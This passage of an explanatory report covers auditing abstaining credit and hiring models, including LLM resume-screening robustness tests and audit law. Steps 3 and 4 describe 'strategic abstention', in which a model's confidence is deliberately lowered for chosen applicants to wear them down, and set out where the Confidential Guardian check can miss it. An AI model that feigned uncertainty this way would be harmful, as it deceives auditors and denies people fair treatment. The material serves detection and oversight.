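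A model could nearly close the gap in coverage between groups by abstaining at random, but its answers would then be no more accurate than if it never abstained. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compare each confidence score with one they have mixed with random noise. On photos of birds against land or water, they switched from a score based on the difference between a model's two highest outputs to one that used only the highest output. This cut one model's coverage gap from 13.3 to 4.2 points and raised its overall error rate by 2.3 points, a better tradeoff than adding noise. On a second set of photos, the same change barely affected that model's gap and raised the worst group's error rate by 5.4 points, and adding noise did at least as well. An auditor could run this comparison before accepting a new abstention rule as fairer.

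The gap at one threshold may not be typical of others. If a group makes up a share π of applicants, and A is the probability that a random member has higher confidence than a random non-member, the group's average shortfall in coverage over all thresholds is:

(1 − π)(½ − A)

For a group that makes up 2 percent of applicants, the average shortfall is about 20 points when A is 0.3, but it could be larger or smaller at the lender's own threshold.

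### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with the threshold. The auditor ranks the cases by the model's confidence, highest first. For each k, the auditor then plots the error rate among the first k cases against their share of the total. If confidence is a good guide to accuracy, the curve starts low and rises as the model answers more cases.

Several measures reduce the curve to one number, and lower is better for each. If e_k is the number of errors among the k most confident of N cases, simple versions are:

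AURC = (1/N) Σ e_k / k

e-AURC = AURC − (AURC if every error ranked last)

AUGRC = (1/N) Σ e_k / N

AURC is the area under the curve, or the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed AUGRC, which averages wrong answers as a share of all cases instead of only the answered ones. The table shows the three measures for ten cases with one error.

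| Position of the error (1 = most confident) | AURC | e-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.283 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.183 | 0.090 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

Moving the error from first to second place cuts AURC by a third but AUGRC by only a tenth. Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. They add that e-AURC, designed to isolate the quality of the ranking, still depends on the model's accuracy. They compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the rankings under AUGRC and AURC differed substantially on five.

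Their argument seems right for a lender with a fixed threshold. Everyone above the threshold gets an automatic decision, so an error at 99 percent confidence does the same harm as one at 96 percent. But all three measures average over thresholds that the lender will never use. An auditor should first report coverage and selective risk at the real threshold, and use the three measures mainly to compare confidence scores. The auditor can also weight errors by the harm they do instead of counting them equally. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing for different loss functions, because accuracy alone can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other.

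Each group needs its own curve because a small group has little effect on the overall curve. Jones and colleagues also found that a small group's curve can slope in the opposite direction from the overall one.

An audit should also report both coverage and selective risk for each group. Suppose the model answers for 5 percent of one group and is wrong about 40 percent of those people, while it answers for 90 percent of established borrowers and is wrong about 5 percent of those. Then 2 percent of the whole first group get a wrong answer, compared with 4.5 percent of all established borrowers. The first group looks better served by that measure only because the model answers for so few of its members.

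### How many cases are enough

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that the data still allow at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Answered cases with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

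The pilot scheme in the earlier table made no errors in 60 answered cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. A single error would have raised that limit to 7.7 percent, and three errors to 12 percent.

Only answered cases count toward a group's error rate, so if the model answers for a fifth of the group, the auditor needs about 300 people to get 60 answers. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 of its cases. That rule excludes the most erratic rates, but 25 cases are too few to show that the model is safe for a group.

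The cases must also be independent. Ten rewritten versions of one applicant's file are evidence about only one applicant. If an auditor tests 20 groups at 95 percent confidence and each has an error rate just above the limit, on average one will pass by luck. Raising the confidence level to 99.75 percent for each group corrects for this, but the auditor then needs 117 answers without an error, instead of 59, to show that a group's error rate is below 5 percent.

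Many unfamiliar groups will never supply that many answers with known outcomes. The audit should list such a group as untested, because an error rate of zero from eight cases would mislead readers. Until better evidence exists, the lender should ask or defer instead of relying on the model's scores for the group. It could combine data from several years, or from recent immigrants from different countries, though a combined error rate can hide poor results for one country. Small exploratory loans would supply new outcomes.

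Statistical guarantees do not remove the problem. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) examined several methods for keeping a model's error rate below a target. When the threshold was chosen only because it met the target on past data, without a statistical bound, the error rate exceeded the target in up to 73 percent of trials. Proper bounds worked on familiar groups, but all of them rely on an assumption that fails for new groups. A cautious correction for each group kept errors down only by leaving the model to decide almost no cases, so a lender would have to send nearly everyone in the group to a loan officer.

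The same paper recommends that, alongside each held-out group, auditors run the test on a random split of the familiar data as a control. If the random split fails too, the cause is probably a software fault rather than the new group.

### Step 2: Compare paired records

A paired test compares the model's responses to two versions of a record that differ in one respect. The response should stay the same if only the presentation or an irrelevant trait changes, but it should change if decisive evidence is removed. An auditor can run this test on the nurse's file today because it doesn't require repayment outcomes.

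In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (September 2026) tested how a resume's presentation affects LLM screening. They used an American database of occupations to create 102 artificial candidates for 17 jobs, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each job. They wrote each resume in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, continuous paragraphs, polished prose in the style of an AI system, and text with the kind of errors software makes when extracting a document. An automatic check rejected any version that changed the facts, and 505 of the 510 passed.

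Chen and Xiao had language models score each resume separately, then compared the scores of two candidates for the same job. Validity is how often the stronger candidate got the higher score. The flip rate is how often the result of the comparison changed when both resumes changed form.

| System | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 64.4% | 41.4% |
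| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

The best model still reversed or otherwise changed its judgment in three in ten comparisons. Keyword matching was very stable, but mainly because the rewritten resumes kept most of the key phrases, and it picked the stronger candidate less than half the time. A system that gave everyone the same score would never change its judgment, so an auditor has to report both how often judgments change and how often the system picks the stronger candidate.

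The flip rates may overstate the harm. About a fifth of the pairs were between candidates of the same level, where a tiny change in either score is enough to count as a flip. The models were also all small, with public weights, and larger ones may be steadier. An auditor should also score each unchanged file several times to see how much of the variation is chance.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested the effect of removing evidence from resumes. They took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labor market and generated a baseline resume for each that contained only the required qualifications. They then removed evidence of one, two or three required qualifications, or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 resumes. Four language models judged each resume 20 times. Human experts agreed with the intended ranking of edited and unedited resumes in about 80 percent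 of comparisons, so some edits were not clear-cut.

The table shows the percentage of the 14 jobs for which removing evidence had the right effect. A fall of any size counts.

| Model | Shortlisted less often, one removed | Shortlisted less often, three removed | Lower score, one removed | Lower score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
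| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

The models usually gave a lower score out of 100 when evidence was missing, but often shortlisted the candidate anyway. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. Asking about each qualification separately did not reliably help, since the rate at which models detected removed evidence ranged from 26 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

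In side-by-side comparisons of two resumes, all four models chose the stronger candidate significantly more often when that candidate's resume came second. Two of them chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when their resume came first.

In a test of Indian surnames associated with different castes, changing the name had no statistically significant effect, but individual scores could still differ sharply. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave scores of 55 and 78 to two versions of a software resume that lacked two qualifications, though only the surname differed. With names common in the United States, the researchers found 29 significant differences between groups for Nemotron-3-Ultra and none for the other three models, a contrast that an average over several models would have hidden.

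Neither study measured whether a model asks for evidence or defers when it should, so an audit of how a model treats unfamiliar people has to measure this. The altered loan files described earlier for training can also serve as tests if the developer has not trained the model on them. The auditor could add a version of the nurse's file written as a letter instead of a table, and the model should respond to both versions in the same way.

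For a trained model, presentation includes how the software records a fact, so the auditor should also compare the nurse's score when her months of credit history are left blank with her score when they are entered as zero.

The direction in which the responses change shows whether the changes are bias or noise. Suppose the auditor changes only the name and birthplace in 200 files, and the response changes in 12. If six changes favor the foreign-born version and six go against it, the system is unstable but not obviously biased. If 11 of the 12 go against it, bias is a more likely explanation than chance, which would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1 percent of the time.

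### Step 3: Follow abstained cases to the end

An abstention leaves an application undecided, and a lender can use it to turn people away without refusing them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dishonest lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" and then wears them down with complicated reviews or demanding requests, so regulators see fewer outright refusals. An honest lender with a slow process could produce the same result by accident.

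The auditor should therefore record how long each person waits, how many requests they get, whether they drop out, and whether they receive a loan. The table gives an invented example.

| | Established borrowers | Recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 100 |
| Refused | 200 | 18 |
| Withdrew or never replied | 10 | 40 |
| Got a loan | 790 | 42 |

The lender refuses 20 percent of established borrowers and only 18 percent of recent immigrants. But 58 percent of the immigrants end up without a loan, compared with 21 percent of established borrowers. Some of the 40 percent of immigrants who dropped out may have found a better offer elsewhere, so the auditor should contact a sample of them and ask.

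The auditor should include open files when calculating waiting times, because closed files alone can understate the wait. Suppose a lender refers 100 files to its officers, closes 40 within a week and still has 60 open after a month. The median wait among closed files is under a week, but more than half of all applicants have waited over a month.

Finally, the auditor takes a random sample of the cases where the model abstained and has a second reviewer decide them. This reviewer should see the applicant's evidence but not the first decision or any score. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, because complaints come only from people who know how to complain. It should also include people who dropped out. If the two reviewers disagree on 15 of 60 cases, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 16 and 37 percent.

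Disagreement does not show which reviewer was right, and two officers with the same training may agree because they make the same mistake. Repayment eventually shows who was right about the applicants who got a loan. Giving the second reviewer a few cases that the model did answer can also help, since those may include unfamiliar people whom every check missed.

### Step 4: Check that the uncertainty is real

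An audit that measures only accuracy would miss the strategic abstention mentioned earlier, in which an institution lowers a model's confidence for chosen people while its accuracy stays high. The detection method of Rabanser and colleagues, Confidential Guardian, compares the model's confidence with how often it is right:

1. The auditor assembles a reference set of records with known outcomes, including people whom the lender might want to avoid.
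2. The lender makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which prevents it from swapping in another one later but keeps the model secret.
3. For every reference record, the lender proves that the committed model produced the probabilities it reports.
4. The protocol sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy.
5. The auditor learns whether the difference in every bin is below a public tolerance, α, and learns nothing else about the model.

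Steps 3 to 5 use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lender cannot fake the result by inventing confidence scores, and it does not have to hand over a valuable model.

The check looks at each bin because an average over all of them can hide the problem. The usual average is the expected calibration error:

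ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total.

In a test on loan data, Rabanser and colleagues lowered a model's confidence for about 2 percent of people. Its accuracy went from 91.7 to 91.8 percent. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.009 to 0.029, just within the 0.01 to 0.03 that they suggest an auditor might tolerate. In the bin containing the affected people, the calibration error was 0.11.

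The time and communication needed for the proof depend on the model. For the small neural network in the loan test, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per record on a laptop, so a reference set of 9,000 records would take about an hour and 25 gigabytes. For a much larger network that estimated age from photos, the researchers estimated 333 seconds per photo, or about 18 days for their reference set of 4,741. They suggest using a smaller reference set or several computers for such models. A large language model would presumably need far more of both time and communication.

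Small bins can also cause false alarms. If a bin contains 25 people and the model's 60 percent confidence is correct, its measured accuracy will often be 10 points too high or too low by chance. The auditor needs roughly 1,000 people in such a bin before a difference of 3 points is unlikely to be chance. Even a real difference can have an innocent cause, such as a model that was never well calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not as proof of dishonesty.

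The reference set must include the people affected. As the researchers removed more of those people, the method became much worse at detecting the change. If the lender supplies the set, the audit is cheaper, but the auditor has to trust that the lender did not leave anyone out.

Without repayment outcomes for people like the nurse, the method cannot show whether low confidence about her is justified. It also doesn't cover rules outside the model. A lender could send everyone without a file to a slow manual review without lowering any confidence scores, and only the records from Step 3 would reveal this. Rabanser and colleagues tested only neural networks, while many lenders use boosted trees.

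The proof applies to the model the lender committed to. An auditor should also require proofs for a sample of real decisions, to confirm that the same model scored actual applicants.

### What audit law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. It requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary, whereas Colorado gives individuals a right to human review. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how often it scores them above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

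The city's rules do not require a separate count of abstentions. An applicant whom the tool sends to manual review could count as selected, as not selected, or not at all, depending on how the employer keeps its records. The auditor may also leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The rules have no category for recent immigrants.

The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Article 10 requires developers to use data that sufficiently represent the people they intend the system to assess, and to identify gaps in the data. That should lead a developer to notice that every past borrower had a credit file. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the system's instructions. Neither article mentions abstention rates, so a developer could declare an error rate of 5 percent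 without adding that the system abstains for nearly all recent immigrants. These duties, like the Act's rules on human oversight, have been postponed to December 2027.

American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version should matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A bulletin summarizing the guidance, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026), lists validation, monitoring and the analysis of outcomes among the topics, but does not mention abstentions. The guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI.

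The guidance's definition of a model also excludes fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The guidance would cover a bank's scoring model but might not cover a one-line rule that rejects every applicant without a credit file.

In November 2026 the OCC added a framework for its examiners, aimed mostly at generative AI and AI agents. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), whose title is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, and OCC (2026) advises examiners that uses with more serious consequences may need more human oversight and more independent validation. It is not legally binding, but banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). None of the framework's sixteen components is specifically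 about abstentions, but an examiner could ask for abstention rates under performance monitoring or testing.
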